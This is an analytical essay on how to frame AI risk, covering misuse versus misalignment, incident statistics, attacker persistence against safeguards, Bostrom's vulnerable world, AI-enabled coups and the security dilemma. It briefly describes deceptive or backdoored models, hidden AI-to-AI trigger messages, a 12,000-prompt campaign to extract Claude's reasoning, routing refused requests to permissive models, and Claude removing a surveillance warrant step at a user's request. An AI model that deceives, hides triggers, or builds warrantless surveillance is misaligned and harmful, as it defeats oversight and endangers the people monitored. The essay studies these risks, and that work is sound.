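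But Grace's example doesn't show that the three questions are useless. Engineers could try to build systems with better aims, legislators could restrict their sale, and a tax could make Bob pay for some of the risk he imposes on others. Any of these might prevent the disaster, and people would be more likely to think of all three if they asked separately about the AI, its buyers and the rules.

### Ngo's misaligned coalitions

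In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk that draws on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argues that when AI systems become agents, people will misuse them mostly by telling them to do something harmful on their own, and that from then on the process will look much the same as if the AI had started it.

Ngo thinks the technical defences also overlap. Developers need similar tools to monitor users and to monitor AIs. An attacker may plant a hidden trigger that makes a model behave badly, and a deceptive model may be waiting for a chance to turn on people. In both cases, engineers have to look for inputs that radically change the model's behaviour. A secret message that one AI uses to make another do something bad resembles a jailbreak, a prompt that a user writes to get around a model's safeguards.

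He argues that the type of actor matters more for governance than whether a human or an AI is in charge. Militaries have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, though people usually discuss these weapons as a danger from terrorists. The danger from terrorists is a reason not to release powerful models openly. But a military will have AI whether or not companies publish their models, and open models may help everyone else with defence, so the danger from militaries can support releasing them. Similarly, a misaligned AI on a lone server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that a major military has deployed widely.

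Ngo therefore suggests thinking about "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately. His examples include terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations. He says we usually don't need to know who is in charge inside the coalition. He hopes the idea will bring together people who worry about small groups getting hold of AI and those who worry about governments or large companies having too much of it.

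The proposal deals well with a criminal gang whose AI agents plan most of its crimes. But whether humans or AIs lead may still matter, because a government can threaten human leaders with prison or offer them a deal, and these tactics might not work on an AI. The proposal also remains a version of the actor framing, because it counts only coalitions that are trying to seize power. In Byrnes's war example, both countries could be acting legitimately.

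The older categories remain in use. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) reviews misuse, misalignment and concentration of power as separate families of disaster, but says they can overlap. Allowing overlap avoids the main difficulty in Grace's example without a new term.

### A company that knows the risk

Suppose a company finds in testing that its new model substantially helps people who want to make a dangerous virus. Its managers estimate a 1% chance that someone will use it to kill large numbers of people. They would be horrified if this happened, but a rival is about to release a similar model, so they release theirs anyway. A year later, a small group uses the model to start an epidemic.

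Grace's account fits this kind of harm well. The attackers wanted the deaths, while the company wanted revenue and accepted the risk of deaths to get it. The disaster required both choices, so calling it misuse correctly describes the attackers' part but leaves out the company's. Her account doesn't settle how much blame the company deserves, but it does suggest looking for a second remedy that addresses how the company collected the revenue while other people bore most of the risk.

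Ngo's proposal covers less. The attackers are a misaligned coalition if they are trying to gain power, but not if they only want to kill people. The company isn't one, because it is trying to sell a product, and selling a dangerous product is not seizing power, even if the release broke a law. If the model itself sought power after its release and recruited people to help it, the model and its helpers would form a misaligned coalition, but the managers who released it still would not.

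In legal terms, the managers were reckless if the risk was substantial and unjustifiable. They would probably reply that the model also helps researchers develop vaccines, and that the rival's release would have created the same danger anyway. Whether they are right depends on how large those benefits are and how much danger their own release added. Everyone agrees that the managers did not want an epidemic, so asking what they wanted cannot settle whether they were reckless.

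### Counting intentions

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks for *The AI Risk Repository*, a project based at MIT, and had enough information to code 1,480 of them by cause. They code a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. The rest are coded as "other", mostly because the source does not make the intent clear.

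| Group of risks | Intentional | Unintentional | Other or unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coded risks | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 85% | 3% | 13% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Competitive dynamics | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Concentration of power | 35% | 33% | 31% |
| Multi-agent risks | 28% | 43% | 28% |
| Environmental harm | 10% | 67% | 23% |

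The 35% for intentional risks covers what AI systems intend as well as what people intend, so it is not the share that comes from malicious people. The categories in which a human intentionally causes the risk add up to about 23%. Even this includes more than malice, since an expected outcome can be a side effect that nobody wanted.

Despite this definition, two-thirds of the environmental risks are labelled unintentional, although anyone who builds a data centre expects it to use a great deal of electricity. This is probably because Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its original authors presented it, without inferring intent. Competitive dynamics are almost evenly split, perhaps for a similar reason. A company releases its model early on purpose but doesn't expect it to fail, so the label depends on whether an author emphasises the release or the failure.

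Multi-agent risks arise when several AI systems interact and fail to coordinate, come into conflict, or collude against people's interests. In one example, driving models trained on American and Indian conventions for making way for emergency vehicles blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although they all had the goal of clearing the road. In the collection, 43% of multi-agent risks are unintentional, which fits the idea that interactions can cause harm without malice. But these risks make up only 3% of the collection and come from 7% of the documents, so a few authors' choice of words could change the figures considerably.

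The repository is good evidence of how people write about AI risk, but it does not record likelihood or severity, so it cannot show how dangerous each kind of risk is. An entry about plagiarism counts as much as one about a pandemic. The even split between intentional and unintentional risks is therefore no reason to split a safety budget evenly. A single person coded each risk, discussing it with the team where relevant.

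Counts of real incidents vary much more. An early coding of 100 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, classed four as "deliberate or expected", 72 as accidents and 24 as unclear. A later classification of 988 incidents in the same database used the MIT AI Risk Repository's categories and found 416 intentional, 560 unintentional and 12 other. The repository's *Incident overview* now puts the intentional share at about half, and its *Incident timeline* shows that share rising every year from 2021 to 2025.

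Part of the rise is probably real, since scams and fake videos have become much easier to make. The figures also depend on what people choose to report and how software classifies the reports. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) found that several AI models agreed with expert consensus on causes at least as well as two human reviewers agreed with each other, but the pilot covered only ten incidents.

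A larger problem is that incident reports record fraud much better than competitive pressure. A fake video has a victim and usually someone who made it on purpose. When a company cuts testing short to beat a rival, there is nothing to report until something goes wrong, and even then the report may describe only a faulty product. To find such cases, investigators would have to record separately what the company wanted, what it expected, and what it could have found out.

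## The case for concentrating on malicious actors

One argument for concentrating on malicious actors is that they search for weak points and adapt when a defence holds, unlike a machine part that fails from wear. This is a stronger argument than one based on incident counts, which can't show how much attention malicious actors deserve.

### Attackers and random failures

Suppose an AI model's safeguard against dangerous requests has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing on each independent try. Over 10,000 tries, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). The figure is roughly the same for any large number of tries, n, if each has a 1-in-n chance of failure.

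This calculation applies to anyone who makes 10,000 tries, malicious or not. But a curious student who happens to get a dangerous answer will probably do nothing with it, while an attacker will use it. The attacker may also resend the request that worked, and a safeguard that had failed once in 10,000 tries would then fail almost every time. Attackers can also raise their chance of success above 63%. If exactly one wording in 10,000 gets through, someone who tries each wording once is certain to find it, after about 5,000 tries on average.

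*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, describes a real search of about this size. A rival lab wanted Claude to reveal its reasoning, which the lab could use to train its own model. It sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. The vast majority failed, but the lab used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Someone who wanted help with a weapon could search the same way.

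Attackers also weaken the protection that comes from having several safeguards. If two safeguards each miss one dangerous request in 100, and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same request only once in 10,000, but an attacker looks for requests that get past both. Similarly, engineers design electricity grids to keep running after the loss of any one line. Chance faults seldom take out two important lines at once, but a saboteur can choose two and cut them on a freezing evening, when demand is high.

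Defenders can limit the number of tries. If a company closes each account after ten suspicious requests, one account has only a 0.1% chance of success, and an attacker needs 1,000 accounts to make 10,000 tries. This makes attacks more expensive but does not rule them out. Anthropic attributes one campaign to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. In another case, Anthropic banned an operator's accounts, and the operator was back within days.

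Malicious actors differ less sharply from structural causes than from random faults, because companies under competitive pressure also search for weak points. If a regulator bans one way of cutting costs, the grid companies in the price war will look for another. But they are looking for savings, and the cheapest shortcut is rarely the most damaging.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

An attacker's persistence matters more as the tools become more destructive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons are grey partly because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines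 a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some people would use one out of hatred or curiosity, for extortion, or because of a delusion.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people and states have very diverse motives. A few of these actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so badly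 harmed them.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What makes devastation likely | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can bring it about | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors have incentives to use their destructive capabilities | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe |
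| Type 2b | A great many actors have incentives to do slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| Type 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated actors would go ahead with it | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

Only the first type depends on people with unusual motives. Suppose one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction. If 1,000 people can make one, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about 0.1%. If 100 million people can, we should expect about 100 of them to use it. Spreading a capability widely can therefore be dangerous even though almost everyone who gets it is harmless.

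The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to build and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom first imagines that five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that kills billions, a single success would be enough to bring down civilisation, and he thinks this would probably happen within a few years. He points out that both al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, sought nuclear and biological weapons.

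The Type 2 vulnerabilities support the critics of the actor framing, since ordinary motives are enough to cause the disaster. Bostrom imagines Manhattan Project scientists who calculate a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion will ignite the atmosphere and need ten more years to be certain. They might test the bomb anyway because they fear Hitler will get one first. Nobody would want the resulting disaster, but Bostrom classifies it as Type 2a rather than as a Type 0 accident, because the strategic situation pushed the scientists to proceed. Type 1 is also partly structural, because it depends on weak policing as well as on the people the police fail to stop.

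Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is heading towards easily made weapons of mass destruction and warns against relying too much on governance.

In *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018), Émile Torres, another philosopher, examined who might belong to the apocalyptic residual by asking who would press a button that destroyed the world. The candidates include believers who expect a better world to follow the apocalypse, radical environmentalists who want humanity gone for nature's sake, people who would end all life to end all suffering, and loners with a grudge against everyone. In Torres's account, such a catastrophe needs both a willing agent and a suitable tool.

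People willing to cause mass harm have existed for a long time, and their lack of tools and skill may have protected everyone else. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons still failed. That failure is much less reassuring if a chatbot can supply the skill such people lack.

### Biology: a trial with novices

The best public test of this possibility in biology found little effect, although the AI models it used are now old. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' usual filters for dangerous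 questions turned off. The participants received training only in laboratory safety and how to use AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance easily explains a difference of one person. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Pooling the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

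The trial was too small for such hard tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial is still decent evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not make virology easy for beginners, but it is much weaker evidence about people with some training or the models of late 2026.

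Anthropic's tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company says it cannot give the same assurance about its current models, and has put stronger restrictions on them.

### Cyberattacks: a test without humans

An AI model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, so the attacker's own skill matters less than in a laboratory. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports how three OpenAI models did against the institute's hardest simulated company network. The institute had followed good security practice and left no deliberate way in. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its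 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

According to the AI Security Institute, the best result as of April 2026 on an easier, weakly defended network was three successes in ten attempts, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Results have improved greatly since then, even if the newer test's conditions favored the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A member of the public who asked the released model to attack a real company would face all the obstacles that the test left out.

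Another outside test also found a big improvement, with clearer limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, set challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top category.

Attacks on real organisations had not risen to match by early November 2026. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), nevertheless expected an unprecedented rise within months. Horne blamed "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long" rather than new kinds of attack, and AI can now find and exploit these vulnerabilities on a huge scale. His diagnosis includes both a malicious actor and years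 of neglect by everyone else. Fixing the vulnerabilities would help against every attacker, without the need to identify any of them first.

### Misuse outside the laboratory

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of what malicious people do with one company's models. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas that include cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and weapons. Some of the cases are large:

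- An operation that Anthropic links to Russian espionage planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. From one government authority in North Africa, it stole over 300,000 national identity records.
- Suspected members of a criminal group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work.
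- A Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 fake AI personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. At least 25,000 people talked to them within two weeks.

Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need much skill to carry out sophisticated attacks. Individuals working alone attacked many victims in campaigns that would have taken a skilled team a year earlier. If this is right, lack of skill may be holding back the apocalyptic residual less than it used to, at least for cyberattacks.

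The cases are better evidence of what is possible than of what is common. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and says they are not typical. It cannot rerun the attacks without AI to see how much difference Claude made. The company also has an interest in showing that it catches criminals. WDBO, a Florida radio station, noted that the report came out while Anthropic was planning to go public, and two days after one of its researchers resigned because he thought neither Anthropic nor its competitors were developing AI responsibly.

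A broader sample comes from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them used AI to make malware or other tools for attacks. This shows what the banned users wanted to do, but not how often they succeeded or how many other malicious users went undetected.

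### When the malicious actor is in charge

The most dangerous malicious actors may already hold high office. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. So far, anyone attempting this has needed many helpers, including soldiers to take over buildings and officials to run the state, and those helpers could refuse. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building. If AI systems could do the work of the soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need their consent.

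Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its models to serve one person, and those models might later spread through the army and the government. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup or develop new weapons. In each case, the danger comes from a president, a general or a company executive who might pass any background check.

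AI cannot yet replace an army, so the argument is about future systems. It also assumes that the plotters have a large enough advantage over everyone else, since a parliament or a rival company with similar AI might stop them. But one of Anthropic's cases shows on a small scale how AI can remove the need for helpers. A single user, probably an independent consultant, had Claude do most of the engineering for a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards and can produce a dossier on any phone number. At the user's request, Claude removed the step that required a warrant. A team of human engineers might have objected or told a journalist. Anthropic banned the account, but the agency runs the platform on its own computers and could keep using it.

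The possibility of a coup supports the first claim of the actor framing, that serious harm starts with bad intent. It also undermines the idea that AI is safe enough in good hands, because the people officially responsible for it could be the ones who attempt the coup. Davidson and colleagues propose remedies that include rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to the strongest systems among several institutions. These would restrain a president as well as a terrorist, and they do not require anyone to know in advance which officials will turn out to be dangerous.

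### Recognising a malicious actor

Intentions are hard to see from outside. Anthropic describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for biological research that could lead to medicines or weapons. Some had hidden their location or disguised their work. Even after investigating, the company wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It adds that scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. The Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

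The problem is worse because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a model's ten million users are planning an attack, and a filter catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged user in a thousand is an attacker. The company can investigate every flagged user at great expense, or block them all and lose many legitimate researchers.

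For advanced biology, Anthropic wants to rely less on guessing users' intentions from what they type. It thinks the only safe way to offer such capabilities is to limit them to users whose identity and institution it has checked. These checks should stop many outsiders, but they would not have stopped Bruce Ivins, the Army biodefense researcher whom the FBI blames for the 2001 anthrax attacks, the worst biological attacks in US history.

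In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Investigators pursued Steven Hatfill, a former Army biodefence researcher, for years, and the government paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million. The FBI then concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the same Army laboratory, who had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years and had helped the FBI examine the evidence. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case against him never went to trial. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

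If the FBI was right that Ivins carried out the anthrax attack, it was clearly misuse, and looking for a malicious person was the correct response. But Ivins had access to anthrax because his job was to protect people from it. The Department of Justice suggested that he may have wanted to save his vaccine programme by creating a scare. After the attacks, the government greatly expanded biodefence research, which gave many more scientists access to dangerous pathogens. That may have been worthwhile, but strengthening the good actors also increases the number of insiders who could carry out an attack. Rules that apply to every scientist, such as counting stocks and requiring two people to be present, do not depend on identifying the malicious one.

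Trustworthy organisations can also lose control of their tools. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's access key for an AI model and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would have looked to the AI provider like those of a legitimate customer.

### Access depends on competitors too

Even perfect vetting by one developer would protect people only if the alternatives were less capable or equally strict. Anthropic found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. When Claude would refuse a biology request, the operators' system sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Claude's refusals still had some value where the other models were less capable, but how much depends on decisions that Anthropic does not control.

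Such refusals also become less useful over time. When the AI Security Institute compared models' cyber abilities in 2026, the best recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so vetting customers may give defenders only a few months to fix their systems.

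Developers also have a competitive reason to vet customers less strictly. A defender of the actor framing can answer that every developer should have to meet the same vetting standard. This would make it harder for malicious people to find a developer with weaker checks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend the same kind of remedy for structural risks.

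## Aggressors and insecure states in security studies

A government can require every AI developer on its territory to vet customers, but no authority can impose such a rule on governments. People who study war have long dealt with this problem, and their field, security studies, has its own version of the dispute about the actor framing. Some scholars trace wars mainly to aggressive leaders and states. Others argue that states seeking only safety can frighten each other into an arms race or even a war.

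### Three places to look for the causes of war

In 1951 Kenneth Waltz, then a graduate student at Columbia University, was cramming for an oral examination and found that books on international relations kept contradicting one another. He realised that their authors were looking for the causes of war in three different places. He built his dissertation on this idea and published it as *Man, the State and War* (1959). The three places are:

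- Human nature: wars happen because people, and especially leaders, are selfish, aggressive or foolish.
- The character of states: wars happen because some states have bad governments or economic systems.
- International anarchy: wars happen because there is no world government to prevent them. ("Anarchy" here means the lack of a higher authority, not chaos.)

People who use the actor framing look in the first two places. Waltz put more weight on anarchy, for reasons he gave in a later essay, *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988). Tribes, empires, nations and street gangs have all fought wars, and so have states with very different economies and ideologies. If war recurs while its apparent causes vary, something constant is probably contributing to it. He concluded that a state of war will exist if everyone lusts for power, but also "if all states seek only to ensure their own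 safety".

Waltz thought we have to look at the states and people involved to understand why a particular war broke out. He did not claim that anarchy explains it. An essay on E-International Relations discusses whether anarchy causes war or merely permits it. The question is fair, because anarchy could leave states free to attack without giving them a reason to. Showing that it does more than permit war requires explaining how it could make peaceful states behave like threatening ones.

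### The security dilemma

John Herz gave such an explanation in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side with no authority above them have to worry about being attacked, so they acquire power to protect themselves. This makes their neighbours less secure, so they prepare for the worst too. Since nobody ever feels entirely safe, the competition continues.

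In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis developed the idea that states can seldom protect themselves without threatening others. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. But Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that could do this could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built its own fleet before the First World War, British leaders said it could only be meant for attacking them. Jervis thinks they were right that the fleet was aimed at Britain, but that they overlooked how easily their own navy could seize German colonies and trade.

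AI can be like the British navy in this respect, because a model that finds weak points in a country's own computer networks can also find them in a rival's. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that if AI helps attackers more than defenders, states will feel more pressure to break into each other's networks pre-emptively.

Good intentions don't remove the security dilemma. Even a government that is sure its neighbour is peaceful today has to consider who might be in power there in ten years, because no leader can bind a successor.

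### Opposite advice for the same rival

Jervis also described two ways leaders misjudge a rival, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"* compares them.

In the spiral model, leaders threaten or punish a rival, believing that it will back down. The rival becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively, so the leaders decide that they were too mild and punish it harder. This can lead two countries with only minor differences into war, so the recommended policy is conciliation.

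In the deterrence model, leaders make concessions believing that these will satisfy the rival. The rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When the leaders finally stand firm, the rival doesn't believe them and may go too far and start a war. Under this model, leaders should therefore stand firm from the beginning.

If a rival's army finishes a huge data centre for military AI, the building will look the same from a satellite whether the rival is insecure or an aggressor. Building a bigger one in response will frighten an insecure rival into building another, but holding back will give an aggressor a lead to exploit.

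Governments have made both mistakes. Many British leaders of the 1930s believed that misunderstanding had helped cause the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis writes that their policy was well designed for a Germany that accepted the existing order, but that it "helped destroy Europe". Senator Tom Connally made the opposite mistake in the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty. He compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed. On this reasoning, any Soviet objection to the treaty would prove that the Soviet Union was planning an attack. The actor framing is especially dangerous when people are so certain of their own innocence that they take another country's fear as evidence of guilt.

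The MIT notes suggest several questions for choosing between the models. Threats are safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because it is only testing whether others have noticed. Some aggressors sincerely believe they are the injured party, and conciliation may be safer with them. It also matters whether a concession would make the rival stronger in the next dispute. Access to advanced AI chips would, since a country can use them to develop better AI and weapons, but a telephone line for discussing accidents would not. A government could therefore sensibly follow the deterrence model on chips and the spiral model on accidents with the same rival.

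### A game between two states

A needless arms race can also start without misjudgement. Another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguishes conflicts driven by misperception from true security dilemmas, in which states can fully understand the situation and still compete. A simple game shows how this can happen.

Two states must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to arm or to show restraint. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other state's are the same with the roles reversed.

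| | The rival restrains | The rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| The state restrains | 4 | 0 |
| The state arms | 3 | 2 |

A state with these preferences is a security seeker. It prefers mutual restraint (4) to arming against a peaceful rival (3), so it would not arm to take advantage of one. Jervis takes the same ranking from Rousseau's stag hunt. If the hunters all stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

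Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. The expected payoff is 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2 from arming, so restraint is at least as good only if *p* is at least two-thirds. A state that puts the chance at 60% expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from arming, so it arms. If its rival reasons the same way, both arm and get 2 each, though both wanted mutual restraint, which would have given them 4 each. Neither has miscalculated, and each can now point to the other's weapons as proof that it was right to worry.

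The threshold depends on the payoffs. If being caught unarmed were much worse, say −4 instead of 0, a state would need to be about 86% sure that its rival would hold back. Jervis thinks this fear of being exploited is the main driver of the dilemma, which is why countries that are hard to conquer can be more trusting. If an arms race were worse for both, with a payoff of 1 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to 50%. A shared fear of losing control of AI could have this effect and so help two rivals hold back. But if mutual arming became the worst outcome, each side might try to convince the other that it would never give way, as in the game of chicken.

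The model can also include a greedy state, which wants gains at others' expense even when it is safe. It gets 4 from arming against a restrained rival and 3 from mutual restraint, with the other payoffs unchanged, so it arms whatever its rival does. If each state thinks there is a 40% chance that the other is greedy, a security seeker expects at most a 60% chance of facing restraint. That is too low for restraint to be worthwhile, so every security seeker arms. In 36% of all pairs (0.6 × 0.6), both states are security seekers and arm only because each fears the other may be greedy.

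If the chance of greed is only 25%, restraint becomes possible but remains fragile, because a security seeker will hold back only if it expects at least eight out of nine other security seekers to do the same.

Governments can also miss the best outcome by failing to consider it. A 1903 British army memorandum compared what would happen if Britain built a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

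### Whether the dilemma needs an aggressor

This game depends heavily on the greedy state, and Randall Schweller thinks that theorists such as Waltz have hidden how much their own theories depend on it. In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), he argued that if all states wanted only security and knew this about each other, they would have no threat to guard against. In his view, the possibility that some states are predators sets off the competition.

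The game mostly supports his view. Two security seekers that are sure of each other's motives could still both arm if each expected the other to, but it is hard to see why they would expect it. Rendall's *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (2022) also faults realists for assuming that states pursue security. He argues that states can survive under many different policies, so competition doesn't eliminate reckless aggression such as Russia's war on Ukraine.

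If Schweller is right, the security dilemma is not a purely structural explanation, because it requires possible aggressors as well as anarchy. This supports the actor framing, but only to a limited extent, since the aggressors don't have to exist. In the example with a 40% chance of greed, 36% of the pairs contain no aggressor. Arresting or deposing somebody in those countries would achieve nothing, because the problem is that neither state can tell whether the other is greedy.

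Charles Glaser, who defended Jervis's account in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), thinks that states can often find out whether a rival is greedy or merely insecure. A peaceful state can cut its forces, pass up an easy chance to expand, or buy weapons that are useful mainly for defence. These steps are costly signals, which means that a greedy state would give up more by taking them than a peaceful one would. A speech about peace is not a costly signal, because an aggressor can give the same speech.

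Andrew Kydd turned this idea into a two-round model in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). The states first play for small stakes, then see each other's move and play for large ones. With the payoffs from the game above, if each state thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that the other is a security seeker, both would arm in a single round. The two-round version adds an opening round with payoffs half as large, after which a state treats any rival that armed as greedy. The expected totals over both rounds are as follows.

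| | Restrains in the opening round | Arms in the opening round |
|---|---|---|
| Security seeker | 3.33 | 3.17 |
| Greedy state | 3.17 | 3.33 |

The security seeker does better by showing restraint. The greedy state could show restraint at first and then exploit the trust this earned, but it would gain less than by arming openly, because it would have to give up too much in the opening round. The two types therefore behave differently, so two security seekers will recognise each other and show restraint when it matters most.

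With these payoffs, the opening stakes must be between 40% and 67% of the later stakes. If they are lower, greedy states will pretend to be peaceful, and if they are higher, security seekers will not dare to show restraint. Kydd proved that a suitable range exists however little the states trust each other, but it can be very narrow. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the rival is a security seeker, the opening stakes in this example must be between about 10.5% and 11.8% of the later stakes, and diplomats can't measure stakes that precisely.

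People also find it hard to use such signals. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play a version of Kydd's game for small sums of money. The signals worked to some extent. Peaceful players sent less than 60% of the cooperative signals when the opening stakes were lowest, but nearly 85% when they were highest. However, when players knew there was only a one-in-three chance that their partner was peaceful, pairs who were both peaceful still failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time in the main round, even with well-chosen opening stakes. Governments have more advisers and more time than students in a laboratory, but they have much more to lose, so their failure rate could be higher or lower. The experiment is still a good reason to doubt that peaceful states will reliably recognize each other.

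### Responsible and irresponsible nuclear states

Governments often assume they already know which states are safe instead of looking for signals. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson criticized this assumption in *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* (1999), published the year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. He argued that Western experts and politicians divide the world into countries that can handle nuclear weapons and countries that can't, and that this division rests more on colonial ideas about other peoples than on evidence.

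Gusterson examined four common arguments for keeping nuclear weapons from developing countries: these countries are too poor to afford them, deterrence between them would be unstable, they lack the technical skill to keep the weapons safe, and their leaders are not dependable. He replied that similar objections apply to the established nuclear powers. For instance, people worried that Indian and Pakistani missiles would arrive within minutes, leaving no time to think, but American missiles in West Germany in the 1980s could have reached Soviet territory about as fast. Technical skill was also a problem for the United States. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, which luckily did not explode.

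This is a strong argument against a double standard, but it doesn't show that all governments are equally safe. Some may well have worse safeguards or more reckless leaders. The fair way to find out is to judge every nuclear state's accidents, chain of command and threats by the same standard. One can also oppose the spread of nuclear weapons without calling anyone irresponsible, because each additional nuclear state adds risk. If each had a 1% chance a year of using a weapon by mistake, the yearly chance of at least one such use would be about 5% with five states and nearly 10% with ten.

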